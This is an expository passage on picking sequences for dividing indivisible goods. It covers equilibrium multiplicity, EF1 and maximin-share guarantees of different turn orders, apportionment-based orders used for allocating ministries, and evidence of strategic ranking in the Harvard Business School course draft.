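Kalinowski and colleagues join copies of the evenly spaced example, which has two equilibria, to build examples with more. They add four less valued items at a time and rotate the agents' roles, so that Bob faces Alice's choice in the second group and Carol faces it in the third. The order ABCA is then followed by BCAB and CABC, which together make an ordinary round-robin. In each group, one agent chooses between two equally good first picks, so they conclude that an example with 4m items has 2ᵐ equilibria.

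Goldberg and colleagues checked the count by exhaustive search in 2026 and found that it was too low.

| Items | 2013 count | Count by exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 12 | 8 | 25 |
| 16 | 16 | 140 |
| 20 | 32 | 1,656 |

The correction makes the original point stronger, at least for these sizes. But the construction depends on agents who are exactly indifferent between many bundles. If Alice valued item a slightly more, she would no longer be indifferent in the first group. One could reasonably hope that such ties are the only source of multiple equilibria, so that the equilibrium allocation is unique whenever every agent strictly ranks all the bundles.

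Goldberg and colleagues proved that it need not be. Their example has three agents, six items and the order ABCABC.

| | u | v | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob | 16 | 32 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Carol | 8 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 16 | 1 |

The values in each row are different powers of two, so the preferences are lexicographic and no agent values two different bundles equally. Even so, there are two SPE allocations.

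| Picks in order | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, v, x, w, y, z | u, w: 40 | v, y: 34 | x, z: 33 |
| w, x, y, u, v, z | w, u: 40 | x, v: 40 | y, z: 17 |

Suppose Alice opens with u. Her best remaining item is v, which is also Bob's favourite, so Bob has to take v immediately. Carol then takes x, her favourite. Alice takes w, Bob takes y and Carol gets z.

If Alice opens with w instead, she still wants u, and Bob knows that she will take it on her next turn, so he can safely leave v for later. He first takes x, his second choice, before Carol can get it. Carol could upset this plan by taking u or v, but then Bob would take y, and she would be left with z and an item that she values at 8 or less. She does better with y and z, which are worth 17 to her. Alice then takes u, and Bob gets v as planned.

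Alice has no better opening. If she took v, Bob would take u, and she could get at most 16 + 8 = 24. If she opened with x, y or z, her total could not exceed 4 + 32 = 36, because she has only one more turn. So u and w are her only equilibrium openings, and she ends up with the same two items either way.

There can be two equilibria without any ties between bundles because an agent who cares only about her own bundle is indifferent between allocations that differ only in what the others receive. Backward induction gives a unique result if every agent strictly ranks all the possible allocations. With two agents, strictly ranking the bundles is enough, because Alice's bundle determines Bob's. With three, Alice can hold u and w while Bob and Carol divide the remaining items in several ways.

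### Alice's power over Bob and Carol

Economists call a procedure *bossy* if an agent can change what others receive without changing what she receives herself. Goldberg and colleagues, who trace this notion to Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein (1981), define a game as *bossy at equilibrium* if an agent can change someone else's payoff but not her own by switching from one equilibrium strategy to another while the others keep theirs. This is a demanding version of the idea because Alice never has to make a bad pick to influence the others, since both of her openings are part of an SPE.

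In the six-item example, if Alice opens with u rather than w, Carol's total rises from 17 to 33 and Bob's falls from 40 to 34. Alice herself is indifferent between the two, so a small favour could decide her choice. Goldberg and colleagues observe that Carol would have a reason to offer her a large side payment. If the values were amounts of money, Carol could offer Alice up to 16 to open with u, whereas Bob would pay no more than 6 for her to open with w.

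The number of equilibrium allocations grows quickly when the example is repeated. Goldberg and colleagues take k sets of six items and multiply the values by 64 from one set to the next. The original six values add up to only 63, so the least valuable item in any set is worth more than all the lower sets combined. No agent will give up anything in a higher set for the sake of a lower one. Six items take exactly two rounds, so Alice picks first again once a set is gone.

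She can therefore choose between u and w separately in each set, which gives 2ᵏ equilibrium allocations with 6k items. The proof also has to cover the case where agents start on the next set before finishing the current one. Suppose they have taken w, x and z from the highest set. Alice now wants u, Bob wants v and Carol wants y. Since no two of them want the same item, Alice can leave u for later and start on the next set. But as soon as anyone takes one of these three items, the other two agents have to take theirs.

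Goldberg and colleagues also had to rule out that an agent could gain by taking an item from a lower set just to pass the turn to someone else. They found that such moves can change the order of the picks but add no new allocations. So with 60 items there are 1,024 equilibrium allocations, and Alice receives the same 20 items in all of them.

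## Which order of picking is fair when everyone picks sincerely, 1999 to 2026

If every agent takes her favourite remaining item, nobody has to guess what the others will do. This is a reasonable model when the agents know little about one another's preferences. The question is then which orders are fair whatever the agents' preferences are.

Every recursively balanced sequence gives an EF1 allocation under sincere picking. To prove this, take any two agents, Alice and Bob. Call Alice's picks a₁, a₂, … and Bob's picks b₁, b₂, …, in the order in which they make them. Alice makes her rth pick in round r, and Bob makes his (r + 1)th pick one round later. The item bᵣ₊₁ was therefore still available when Alice chose aᵣ, so she values aᵣ at least as much. Now pair a₁ with b₂, a₂ with b₃, and so on. Bob has at most one turn more than Alice, so every item of his except b₁ has a partner in her bundle.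 If v is Alice's value for an item, adding up the pairs gives

v(a₁) + v(a₂) + … ≥ v(b₂) + v(b₃) + …

Removing b₁ from Bob's bundle therefore ends any envy Alice feels. Amanatidis and colleagues note that the argument works even if the order changes between rounds. If Alice picks before Bob in every round and he gets no more items than she does, she can pair a₁ with b₁, a₂ with b₂ and so on, and she doesn't envy him at all.

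Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2025) show in *Comparing the Fairness of Recursively Balanced Picking Sequences* that only recursively balanced sequences guarantee EF1. In any other sequence, some agent, say Bob, has at some point had at least two more turns than another, say Alice. Let k be the number of turns taken by then, and suppose that k items are worth 1 to everyone and the rest are worth nothing. Bob then gets at least two more valuable items than Alice, so she still envies him after one of his items is removed.

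EF1 thus requires agents to pick in rounds but allows any order within each round. With three agents and seven items, 108 orders are still possible.

### Strict and balanced alternation

Brams and Taylor's *The Win-Win Solution* (1999), a book on dividing property, covers two ways for two people to take turns. *Strict alternation* is the round-robin order ABABABAB, in which Alice has a small advantage in every round. *Balanced alternation* is meant to remove this advantage. It starts with AB and repeatedly appends a copy of the whole sequence with the names swapped, which gives ABBA, then ABBABAAB, and so on. Mathematicians call this the Thue–Morse sequence.

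The name "balanced alternation" can cause confusion because computer scientists usually use it for the snake order, as *Who Picks First?* (Chernulich and Yenmez, 2026) points out. The two orders are the same for four items but differ from the fifth turn onwards.

The comparison of picking orders assumes two people who rank eight items identically. In the table, item 1 is the best and item 8 is the worst. The evenly spaced values are 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1, and the steeper values are their squares, from 64 down to 1.

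| Order | Alice's items | Bob's items | Totals, evenly spaced | Totals, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABABABAB (strict) | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 and 16 | 120 and 84 |
| ABBAABBA (snake) | 1, 4, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 18 and 18 | 106 and 98 |
| ABBABAAB (Thue–Morse) | 1, 4, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 5, 8 | 18 and 18 | 102 and 102 |

The snake order gives the pickers equal totals when the items' values are evenly spaced. The Thue–Morse order does this too, and also when the values are the squares of evenly spaced numbers. No order gives equal totals for all values, because if the best item is worth more than the other seven together, whoever picks first comes out ahead.

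### Orders that maximise expected welfare

In 2011, Bouveret and Lang looked for the order that does best on average. They assumed that all agents value an item only by its place in their ranking, on the same scale, and that all rankings are equally likely. With these assumptions, one can calculate the value each agent should expect from an order before anyone reveals a preference.

*A Parallel Elicitation-Free Protocol for Allocating Indivisible Goods* (2014) reports that, with evenly spaced values, strict alternation was found to give the highest expected sum of the agents' totals for two agents with up to 12 items and for three agents with up to 10. *Welfare of Sequential Allocation Mechanisms for Indivisible Goods* (2015) notes that, for two agents and an even number of items, the orders found to maximize this sum and those found to do most for the worst-off agent were all recursively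 balanced.

Bouveret and Lang conjectured that strict alternation always maximises the expected sum of utilities when values are evenly spaced, and that computing this sum for a given order is NP-hard. In *A Social Welfare Optimal Sequential Allocation Procedure*, Kalinowski, Narodytska and Walsh (2013) proved that strict alternation is optimal for two agents and any number of items. They also showed that the sum can be computed in polynomial time.

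Their method works backwards from the last turn. Suppose p items remain, each agent values them at p, p − 1, …, 1 in her own order of preference, and Alice is about to pick. She takes her favourite, so her expected total is p plus her expected total in the game with the other p − 1 items. To Bob, her pick is a random item. An item worth q to him in the smaller game is worth q + 1 in the current one if he ranks Alice's item below it, which has probability q/p. Its expected value is therefore q + q/p, so Bob's expected total is (p + 1)/p times his expected total in the smaller game.

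For ABAB, the last turn alone gives Bob 1. Adding Alice's turn before it gives her 2 and raises Bob's expected total to 1 × 3/2 = 1.5. Adding Bob's first turn raises his expected total to 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and Alice's to 2 × 4/3 ≈ 2.67. Adding Alice's first turn raises hers to 4 + 2.67 ≈ 6.67 and Bob's to 4.5 × 5/4 ≈ 5.63. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Order | Alice's expected total | Bob's expected total | Sum |
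|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| ABAB | 6.67 | 5.63 | 12.29 |
| ABBA | 6 | 6.25 | 12.25 |

Giving every item to whoever ranks it higher would yield an expected sum of 12.5, and tossing a coin for each item would yield 10. ABAB comes very close to the maximum, but ABBA is almost as good and divides the sum more evenly. The differences matter even less with many items. Kalinowski and colleagues proved that the ratio of the expected sum under any recursively balanced order to the best possible expected sum approaches 1 as the number of items grows. Bouveret and Lang had already stated this result, but their proof contained an error.

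The sum of values is also a poor guide to fairness. In one example with six items, Alice ranks the items 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and Bob ranks them 1, 6, 2, 3, 4, 5. Strict alternation yields a sum of 23, while ABAAAA yields 25 by giving Alice five of the six items. An early turn matters most when the agents have the same ranking and the same values, but every order then yields the same sum, so maximising it cannot help to choose among them.

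### Comparing the worst cases

Celine and colleagues compared recursively balanced orders using two measures of how badly an agent can fare. They made no assumptions about how likely different preferences are.

One measure Celine and colleagues used for a given order was how many times higher the lowest total among the agents could have been under a different order. This ratio can be infinite if the two orders have different first rounds. Suppose Alice values a clock at 2 and a painting at 1, and Bob values only the clock. If Alice picks first, she takes the clock and Bob gets nothing of value, but if Bob picks first, he gets the clock and Alice gets the painting. The researchers therefore compared only orders with the same first round.

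For n agents and m ≥ n items, the largest possible ratio is then min(m − n + 1, n). If the alternative order must also be recursively balanced, the ratio is min(⌈m/n⌉, ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1). With three agents and seven items, these ratios are 3 and 2. Both ratios are the same for every recursively balanced order, so this measure cannot rank those orders.

The other measure is the fraction of her maximin share that each agent is sure to get, and the orders differ on it. The agent who picks last in the first round is usually guaranteed the smallest fraction. Suppose Carol is third in the order ABCABCA. She values two paintings at 10 each, three coins at 1 each, and two other items at nothing. Her maximin share is 3, because she could put each painting in its own part and the coins in the third. Alice and Bob take the paintings, Carol takes a coin, and Alice and Bob may then take the other two coins.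 Carol then gets a third of her maximin share. If she had picked first in the second round, she would have got a second coin.

In general, let tᵣ be the position of Carol's rth turn in the sequence, counting m + 1 as the position of one further turn after the end. Before turn tᵣ, she may have received only r − 1 of tᵣ − n equally valuable items that together make up her maximin share. The guarantee is therefore the smallest value of (r − 1)/(tᵣ − n) for r = 2, 3, …. This formula holds for every recursively balanced order with at least 2n items, and for most shorter ones.

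| Order for seven items | Carol's turns | Guaranteed fraction of the maximin share |
|---|---|---|
| ABC ABC A (round-robin) | 3, 6 | 1/3 |
| ABC CBA A (snake) | 3, 4 | 2/5 |
| ABC CBA C | 3, 4, 7 | 1/2 |

Of the 18 recursively balanced orders that begin with ABC, four have the best guarantee, 1/2, and six have the worst, 1/3. An order always has the best guarantee if the agent who picks last in the first round picks first in every later round. Once there are at least 3n − 1 items, the snake order has only the same guarantee as round-robin, because Carol picks last again in the third round.

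With two agents and eight items, ABBABABA is the only order with the best guarantee, 4/7 of the maximin share. Strict alternation, the snake order and the Thue–Morse order guarantee only 1/2. But the order that protects Bob, who picks second, can also leave Alice with less than him. If both value the items at 8, 7, …, 1, ABBABABA gives Bob 19 points and Alice 17, whereas the snake and Thue–Morse orders give each of them 18.

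Orders that are not recursively balanced can guarantee agents an even larger fraction of their maximin shares. *Online Fair Division with Upgrade Recourse* (Huang and Teh, 2026) discusses the order ABBABB…, which guarantees both agents two thirds of their maximin shares however many items there are. For n agents, it describes orders that guarantee at least 1/(Hₙ + 1), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With ten agents, this is just over a quarter, while the best guarantee from a recursively balanced order falls towards a tenth as the number of items grows. However, these orders do not guarantee EF1. If six items are equally valuable, ABBABB gives Alice two and Bob four, and she still envies him after one of his items is removed.

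### Three fans and seven tickets

When the number of items is not a multiple of the number of agents, some agents must get one item more than others. Chernulich and Yenmez ask whether an earlier turn can compensate those who get fewer. In their example, three fans, Alice, Bob and Carol, share tickets to seven football games. All three rank the games identically, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), and a lottery has put the fans in the order Alice, Bob, Carol.

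| Order | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC ABC A (round-robin) | 1, 4, 7 | 2, 5 | 3, 6 |
| ABC CBA A (snake) | 1, 6, 7 | 2, 5 | 3, 4 |
| ABC BAC C (block-snake) | 1, 5 | 2, 4 | 3, 6, 7 |

In round-robin and snake order, Alice picks first and also gets the extra ticket. In the *block-snake order*, Carol gets the extra ticket, and the fans with fewer tickets, Alice and Bob, pick before her in every full round, swapping places between rounds.

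All three orders satisfy EF1. Chernulich and Yenmez add two conditions, which compare bundles item by item so that the results don't depend on exact values.

Under *no envy toward larger bundles, up to any object* (NEL), someone who gets fewer items must not envy a larger bundle that has lost any single item, even its least valuable one. NEL fails under round-robin because Bob has games 2 and 5, while Alice still has 1 and 4 if she gives up game 7. It also fails under the snake order, where Alice would keep games 1 and 6 and Bob's best game is 2. NEL holds under the block-snake order because Carol's two best games are 3 and 6, and both Alice's 1 and 5 and Bob's 2 and 4 are better, game by game.

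*Alternating advantage under unanimity* (AAU) applies to agents with equally many items when everyone has the same ranking. It compares two agents' best items, then their second-best items, and so on, and requires the agent with the better item to change at every step. Under round-robin, Bob is ahead of Carol at both steps, so AAU fails. Under the snake order, he is ahead at the first step (2 against 3) and behind at the second (5 against 4). Alice and Bob also alternate under the block-snake order, so it is the only one of the three orders that meets all the conditions.

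Chernulich and Yenmez prove that no other kind of picking sequence meets these conditions, whatever the number of agents and items. When all agents have the same ranking, the mth pick is the mth best item, so each condition restricts the order of picks. EF1 requires agents to pick in rounds, NEL puts the agents with fewer items first in each round, and AAU reverses the order within each group from one round to the next. The conditions leave open only who belongs to which group and who starts, which a lottery decides.

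They also give a reason to consider only picking sequences. A rule that turns strict rankings into allocations must be a picking sequence if it meets three conditions: it allocates every item, it ignores what the items are called, and its allocation stays the same if the items each agent receives only move up in her ranking. The last condition is a weak form of *Maskin monotonicity*.

The proof starts with the case where everyone has the same ranking. Listing who receives the best item, the second-best and so on gives a picking sequence. Under any other set of rankings, agents picking in this sequence take the items in some order. If everyone ranked the items in that order, the rule would give each item to the agent who picked it. Changing from this common ranking to the agents' actual rankings only moves their own items up, because each agent preferred her pick to everything taken later.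 The allocation therefore stays the same.

Chernulich and Yenmez acknowledge that the block-snake order can overcompensate agents who get fewer items. If the seven games are worth 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, Alice and Bob get 10 points each and Carol gets only 8, despite her extra ticket. With two fans and 19 games worth 19 down to 1, the fan with nine games gets 99 points and the fan with ten gets 91. A snake order that starts with the nine-game fan would give both 95. Under the same scoring, if r of the n agents get k + 1 items and the others get k, the agents with fewer items average (kn − r − 1)/2 more points than the rest.

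They accept this because nobody has a right to the extra item, and because NEL protects those with fewer items even if the extra item is very valuable. Even if the lottery has treated everyone equally, they argue, people compare what they actually receive, not the chances they had beforehand. In simulations with varied preferences and few items per agent, the group with the extra item still came out ahead in 60 to 78 percent of cases.

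The conditions also conflict with the maximin share. ABC BAC C is one of the six orders with the worst guarantee in the comparison by Celine and colleagues, because Carol picks last in the second round. AAU also rules out the correction that most helps Carol. The National Fantasy Football Championship, a high-stakes contest, uses this correction by repeating the second round's order in the third, so whoever picks last in the first round picks first in the next two. AAU rules out the Thue–Morse order for a similar reason. Chernulich and Yenmez describe the choice between the snake and Thue–Morse orders as normative. They prefer alternation partly because groups can follow it without keeping a tally.

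Sincere picking also needs a rule for ties. Suppose Alice picks before Bob from two tickets, one for Liverpool and one for City. She is indifferent, but he prefers Liverpool. If she takes Liverpool, a swap would help him without harming her. Chernulich and Yenmez propose collecting all the rankings first and resolving each tie in favour of the next picker who has a preference. This keeps the fairness guarantees of the order and makes the allocation efficient item by item. Even without ties, picking in rounds gives people an incentive to pick insincerely, so EF1 conflicts with strategy-proofness.

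### Parties with unequal claims

A coalition party with twice as many seats as another expects more or better ministries. Economists can represent such unequal claims by unequal incomes, while a picking sequence represents them by the number and timing of each party's turns.

Rules for dividing parliamentary seats in proportion to votes can also generate an order of picking, as O'Leary and colleagues explain. These rules divide each party's share by a fixed series of numbers and rank all the quotients. The party with the largest quotient picks first, the next largest quotient gives its party the second pick, and so on. D'Hondt's rule divides by 1, 2, 3, 4, ... and Sainte-Laguë's by 1, 3, 5, 7, .... In the United States, the two rules are named after Thomas Jefferson and Daniel Webster, respectively.

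Suppose three parties with 47, 32 and 21 percent of the votes share seven ministries. The table shows the quotients, with the resulting turns in brackets.

| Rule and divisor | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Hondt, 1 | 47 (1st) | 32 (2nd) | 21 (4th) |
| D'Hondt, 2 | 23.5 (3rd) | 16 (5th) | 10.5 |
| D'Hondt, 3 | 15.7 (6th) | 10.7 | 7 |
| D'Hondt, 4 | 11.8 (7th) | 8 | 5.3 |
| Sainte-Laguë, 1 | 47 (1st) | 32 (2nd) | 21 (3rd) |
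| Sainte-Laguë, 3 | 15.7 (4th) | 10.7 (5th) | 7 (7th) |
| Sainte-Laguë, 5 | 9.4 (6th) | 6.4 | 4.2 |

D'Hondt's order is ABACBAA, which gives the largest party, A, four ministries and the smallest, C, one. Sainte-Laguë's order is ABCABAC, which gives A three and C two. The orders can differ even when the totals are the same. With shares of 45, 37 and 18 percent, both rules give the parties three, three and one ministries, but the smallest party picks fifth under d'Hondt and third under Sainte-Laguë.

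### Ministries in Northern Ireland and Denmark

Northern Ireland uses d'Hondt. In November 1999 the Ulster Unionists and Sinn Féin tied for the eighth turn, because their 27 and 18 seats gave 27/3 and 18/2, both 9. The turn went to the Ulster Unionists, who had more first-preference votes.

The number of ministries mattered as much as the rule. The Ulster Unionists and the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) settled on ten only after they knew the election result. Six or ten ministries would divide equally between unionists and nationalists, while seven, eight or nine would give unionists a majority. O'Leary and colleagues believe that the parties calculated this. The procedure also needed everyone to take part. When the unionist parties boycotted an earlier attempt in July 1999, the SDLP picked six ministries and Sinn Féin four, and an emergency rule voided the result.

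The picks in November suggest that additive preferences describe parties imperfectly. The Ulster Unionists passed over two ministries with large budgets and took Culture, Arts and Leisure. O'Leary and colleagues think the party wanted to keep nationalists from controlling policy on parades, symbols and language. Sinn Féin had picked Agriculture before Education in July, when the only other party picking was also nationalist. In November, when a unionist party might have taken Education, Sinn Féin picked it first. Additive preferences cannot capture these concerns because they count only the ministries a party receives, not who gets the others.

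In Denmark, Copenhagen began using d'Hondt's order to fill posts in its city executive in 1938. Aarhus did the same in 1950, and Odense and Aalborg followed later. Danish parties, unlike those in Northern Ireland, may combine their seats by forming alliances after an election. In Aarhus in 1985, four parties with 21 of the 31 seats formed an alliance, and the other three parties combined their 10 seats in response. The six posts to be filled included that of mayor, which counted as the majority's first pick. The six largest quotients were 21, 10.5, 10, 7, 5.25 and 5, so the majority had turns 1, 2, 4 and 5 and the minority had turns 3 and 6. If the three minority parties had stayed separate, they would have had only one turn between them.

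An alliance can calculate in advance how many turns it is sure to get. An alliance with k of the s seats needs its ith quotient, k/i, to exceed its rivals' (m − i + 1)th quotient to secure i of the m turns, even if all its rivals unite. This simplifies to k > is/(m + 1). In Aarhus, five seats were enough for one turn and nine for two.

### Weighted envy-freeness

To judge such orders, one can adapt EF1 to unequal claims. Let wᵢ be agent i's weight, for example her party's share of the seats. An allocation satisfies *weighted EF1* if, for every two agents i and j with a non-empty bundle Aⱼ, there is an item g in Aⱼ such that

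vᵢ(Aᵢ)/wᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ ∖ {g})/wⱼ.

D'Hondt's order can fail this test. Suppose the seven ministries in the example are equally valuable. Party C gets one ministry for its 21 percent, or 0.048 ministries per percentage point. Party A gets four for its 47 percent, and would still have 0.064 per point if it lost one.

Chakraborty and co-authors studied five traditional apportionment rules in *Picking Sequences and Monotonicity in Weighted Fair Division* (2021). They found that d'Hondt's rule guarantees only a weighted form of PROP1, in which each agent would reach her share of the total value with at most one more item. John Quincy Adams's rule guarantees weighted EF1. It divides by 0, 1, 2 and so on, and counts division by zero as infinity, so every party picks once before any party picks twice. If larger parties go first in the first round, the seven-ministry example again gives ABCABAC.

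The proof for Adams's rule extends the matching argument for equal claims. When Bob is about to pick, having already picked s times, his ratio of picks to weight is no higher than Alice's, so she has already picked at least s × (Alice's weight)/(Bob's weight) times. Suppose her weight is half of his. Her first pick then comes before his second and third, her second before his fourth and fifth, and so on. She values each of her items at least as much as either of the two items of his that are matched to it. Only Bob's first item is unmatched, and weighted EF1 allows her to ignore it.

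These rules belong to one family, and *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited* (2021) matches each member with a fairness condition. The next turn goes to the agent with the lowest (t + y)/w, where w is her weight and t is the number of times she has picked. Setting y to 0 gives Adams's rule, 1/2 gives Sainte-Laguë's and 1 gives d'Hondt's. Under the matching condition, an envious agent may subtract a fraction 1 − y of one item's value from the other bundle and add a fraction y of it to her own. For each y, only one of these divisor rules satisfies the condition, so choosing a rule means choosing how to split that item's value between the two adjustments. With equal weights, all of the rules give recursively balanced orders.

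Adams's rule would have been hard to get accepted in Belfast. If it had applied to every party in the assembly, the Women's Coalition, with 2 of the 108 seats, would have picked a ministry before the Ulster Unionists picked a second.

Chakraborty and co-authors also found that a larger weight can leave a sincere agent worse off under all five rules. An earlier turn can have the same effect. Suppose Alice values w, x, y and z at 10, 9, 8 and 1. Bob likes w best and y next, while Carol likes x best and z next. Under BACA, Bob takes w, Alice x, Carol z and Alice y, so Alice's total is 17. If Alice and Bob swap their first turns, Alice takes w, Bob y, Carol x and Alice z, so her total falls to 11. Brams's result that an earlier turn never hurts a sincere agent still holds when Alice's bundles are compared item by item, because her first item improves from x to w even though her second worsens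 from y to z.

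## Real drafts and strategy-proof alternatives, 2012 to 2026

It is hard to tell whether people in real drafts pick sincerely, because observers usually see what they picked but not what they wanted. But *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2012) compares Harvard Business School students' true preferences with the rankings they submitted.

An earlier version of the paper (Budish and Cantillon, 2010) describes the draft in detail. Every year, about 900 second-year students took ten elective courses each. They submitted rankings, and a computer picked one course per round for every student, following a snake order drawn by lottery. Courses had between 12 and 404 places, which let many students pick the same course before it filled up. Afterwards, students could exchange their courses for any that still had free places.

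A small example, adapted from Budish and Cantillon, shows why a student might misreport. Three students take two courses each, and each of the four courses has two places.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | a | b | c | d |
| Bob | b | a | c | d |
| Carol | a | c | d | b |

If all three rank the courses honestly, Alice and Carol fill course a in the first round, and Bob gets b and c. Suppose Bob lists a first instead. If the lottery puts him first or second, he gets a, and b still has a place for him in the second round. If it puts him last, a is already full and he gets b and c, as before. The misreport therefore helps him in two cases out of three and never hurts him. When it helps him, whichever of Alice and Carol picks later misses her favourite course.

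When there are many students, a student needs very little information to use the trick. She can take her ten favourite courses and rank those that will fill up above those that won't, keeping her true order within each group. Budish and Cantillon prove that this ranking serves her at least as well as an honest one. She would gain nothing from it if all students had the same preferences, because her favourite courses would also be the most popular.

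### What the students submitted

In early May 2005, the school asked students to name their five favourite courses, partly to help it adjust class sizes. The poll was voluntary, and 460 students answered. Later that month, the school held a compulsory trial run and published how oversubscribed each course was. The rankings that counted were due in July. Budish and Cantillon treat the poll answers as the students' true preferences and the July rankings as their strategic ones.

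The May and July rankings differed as the theory predicts. Of the 47 courses that had not filled up in the trial run, students ranked 26 significantly lower in July than in May, and none higher. Of the 12 courses that were oversubscribed at least twice over, they ranked seven higher and none lower.

Most of the shift in July looks strategic, rather than the result of students changing their minds after seeing which courses were popular. Budish and Cantillon asked students about their true preferences again the following January, and demand differed significantly from the May poll for only 16 percent of courses, compared with 49 percent in July. Only 163 students answered in January, which makes differences harder to detect, but the changes that did appear had no systematic connection with popularity.

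The July rankings of 82 percent of the poll's respondents were consistent with a best response to the rankings the other students submitted. Most of the remaining rankings probably reflect changes of mind, but some students misjudged a course's popularity. They moved it down because it had seemed safe in the trial run, and some then failed to get it.

### What misreporting cost

Budish and Cantillon estimated the harm from strategic ranking by simulating the draft with students' submitted and honest rankings, using thousands of random orders. The 12 most oversubscribed courses filled after 2.6 rounds on average, compared with 3.8 if everyone had been honest. Many places in them went to students who wanted another course more. After the draft, 84 percent of students could have taken part in one-for-one exchanges that made everyone involved better off, and these exchanges covered 15 percent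 of all places. Stricter tests of which exchanges students wanted reduce this to 6 percent of places. Honest rankings would have left no such exchanges.

Budish and Cantillon compared bundles course by course and found that strategic play left 45 percent of students clearly worse off and 5.5 percent clearly better off. For almost all the others, whether they gained or lost depends on how much they valued each course. The winners were mostly students with unusual tastes, who could use their early turns on popular courses and still get their favourites later. A student whose favourite was the most popular course could not do this, because she had already put it first.

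### Taking everything at one turn

As the order AABB showed, an agent has no reason to misreport if all her turns are consecutive, but any order that separates two of Alice's turns gives her a reason to misreport for some preferences. Suppose that all the agents have the same ranking, except that Alice's favourite remaining item, x, is at the bottom of everyone else's list. If she takes x immediately, the others take the next-best items before she can pick again. If she takes the next-best item first, x will still be there on her next turn, so she gets x and a better second item than by picking sincerely.

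Keeping the order secret until everyone has submitted a ranking does not remove the incentive to misreport, as Chernulich and Yenmez show with five items. Alice ranks them a, b, c, d, e and Bob ranks them a, c, d, b, e. A coin toss decides between the orders ABABB and BABAA. If Alice submits a, c, b, d, e, she still gets a and b under ABABB. Under BABAA she gets b, c and e instead of the b, d and e her true ranking would give her. The misreport can only help her, whatever the chances of the two orders.

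Chernulich and Yenmez also give a reason why people might be honest anyway. In any draft, no other ranking gives an agent a better worst case or a better best case than the honest one, across everything the others might submit. Someone who knows nothing about the others and looks only at these extremes has no reason to misreport. The Harvard students knew more, because the school had told them which courses were popular.

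Under *random serial dictatorship*, each student takes all her turns in a row. A lottery orders the students, then the first picks all ten of her courses, the second picks ten from what remains, and so on. *Web Appendix for "The Multi-unit Assignment Problem"* (Budish and Cantillon, 2011) compares the expected results of random serial dictatorship with those of the draft.

| Procedure | Students who get their favourite course | Students who get their ten favourites | Average rank of courses received |
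|---|---|---|---|
| Draft with honest rankings | 82.2% | 1.5% | 7.66 |
| Draft with the submitted rankings | 63.3% | 2.2% | 7.99 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 49.0% | 29.7% | 8.74 |

A lower average rank is better, and a student who gets her ten favourites has an average of 5.5. Strategic play reduced the share of students who got their favourite course by 19 percentage points, but random serial dictatorship would have reduced it by another 14. The first row is only a benchmark, since the school could not make everyone be honest.

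The comparison depends on how Budish and Cantillon reconstructed true preferences. The poll covered only five courses, so they ordered the rest as the students had in July, which probably understates the strategic behaviour. They also had to decide whether a puzzling July ranking reflected a mistake or a change of mind. The order of the table stayed the same in three checks that used other assumptions about true preferences. Under those assumptions, between 81 and 93 percent of students could expect a better average rank from the manipulated draft than from random serial dictatorship.

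An advantage of random serial dictatorship is that almost 30 percent of students would get their ten favourite courses. A student who cared only about getting that exact schedule would prefer it to the draft, but the draft does better if each course has some value of its own.

### Why serial dictatorship does badly on average

Budish and Cantillon trace the poor results to what they call *callousness*. A student with an early turn takes her second, third and tenth choices even if they are someone else's first choice. Suppose Alice and Bob divide four items, which Alice ranks a, b, c, d and Bob ranks b, a, c, d. Each values the items at 4, 3, 2 and 1, from most to least preferred.

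Under ABBA, Alice gets a and d, worth 5 to her, and Bob gets b and c, worth 6 to him. Sincere and strategic picking lead to the same allocation here. Under AABB, Alice takes a and b, worth 7, and leaves Bob with 3, so she gains 2 and he loses 3. If Bob goes first, the roles are reversed, so before the lottery each can expect 5.5 from the snake order and only 5 from serial dictatorship. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, which would make the difference larger.

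No trade after the lottery can undo the loss, because Alice already has her two favourites. If preferences are additive, serial dictatorship is Pareto-efficient among allocations that give each agent the same number of items as it does. Drafts with separated turns can fail this test. Chernulich and Yenmez give an example with the order ABBA, in which Alice values four items at 4, 3, 2 and 0.5 and Bob values them at 100, 3, 2 and 1. Alice gets the first and last items, and Bob gets the other two. If they swapped bundles, her total would rise from 4.5 to 5 and his from 5 to 101. So efficiency after the lottery is a poor guide to how well people can expect to do before it.

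### Giving later agents more items

A serial dictatorship could compensate agents who choose late by giving them more items. In a *quota serial dictatorship*, each agent takes a fixed number of items, her quota, in consecutive turns. Chernulich and Yenmez note that Bouveret, Gilbert, Lang and Méroué choose the quotas to optimise welfare in *Constrained Serial Dictatorships Can Be Fair* (2025).

When the three heirlooms are divided under ABB, Alice takes the clock, worth 3 to her, and Bob gets the painting and the ring, worth 5 to him. Neither envies the other or can gain by misreporting. The order is also recursively balanced, so it guarantees EF1 for any preferences the heirs have.

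With more items, the right quotas depend on what the items are worth. Suppose Alice and Bob both value seven items at 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If Alice first takes three and Bob then takes the other four, she gets 18 and he gets 10. He still envies her after her best item is removed, because her other two are worth 11. If she takes two and he takes five, the totals are 13 and 15, which satisfies EF1. But if all seven items were equally valuable, those quotas would give Alice two items and Bob five. Quotas would not have helped at Harvard, because every student there needed ten courses.

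Quotas can at least protect those who get fewer items. Chernulich and Yenmez find that only one kind of draft is strategy-proof and also meets NEL, their condition on envy toward larger bundles. In it, everyone with the smaller quota picks before everyone with the larger one. For the three fans and seven tickets, the first fan takes games 1 and 2, the second takes 3 and 4, and the third gets 5, 6 and 7. The block-snake order spreads the games more evenly but isn't strategy-proof.

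### Swap offers between two agents

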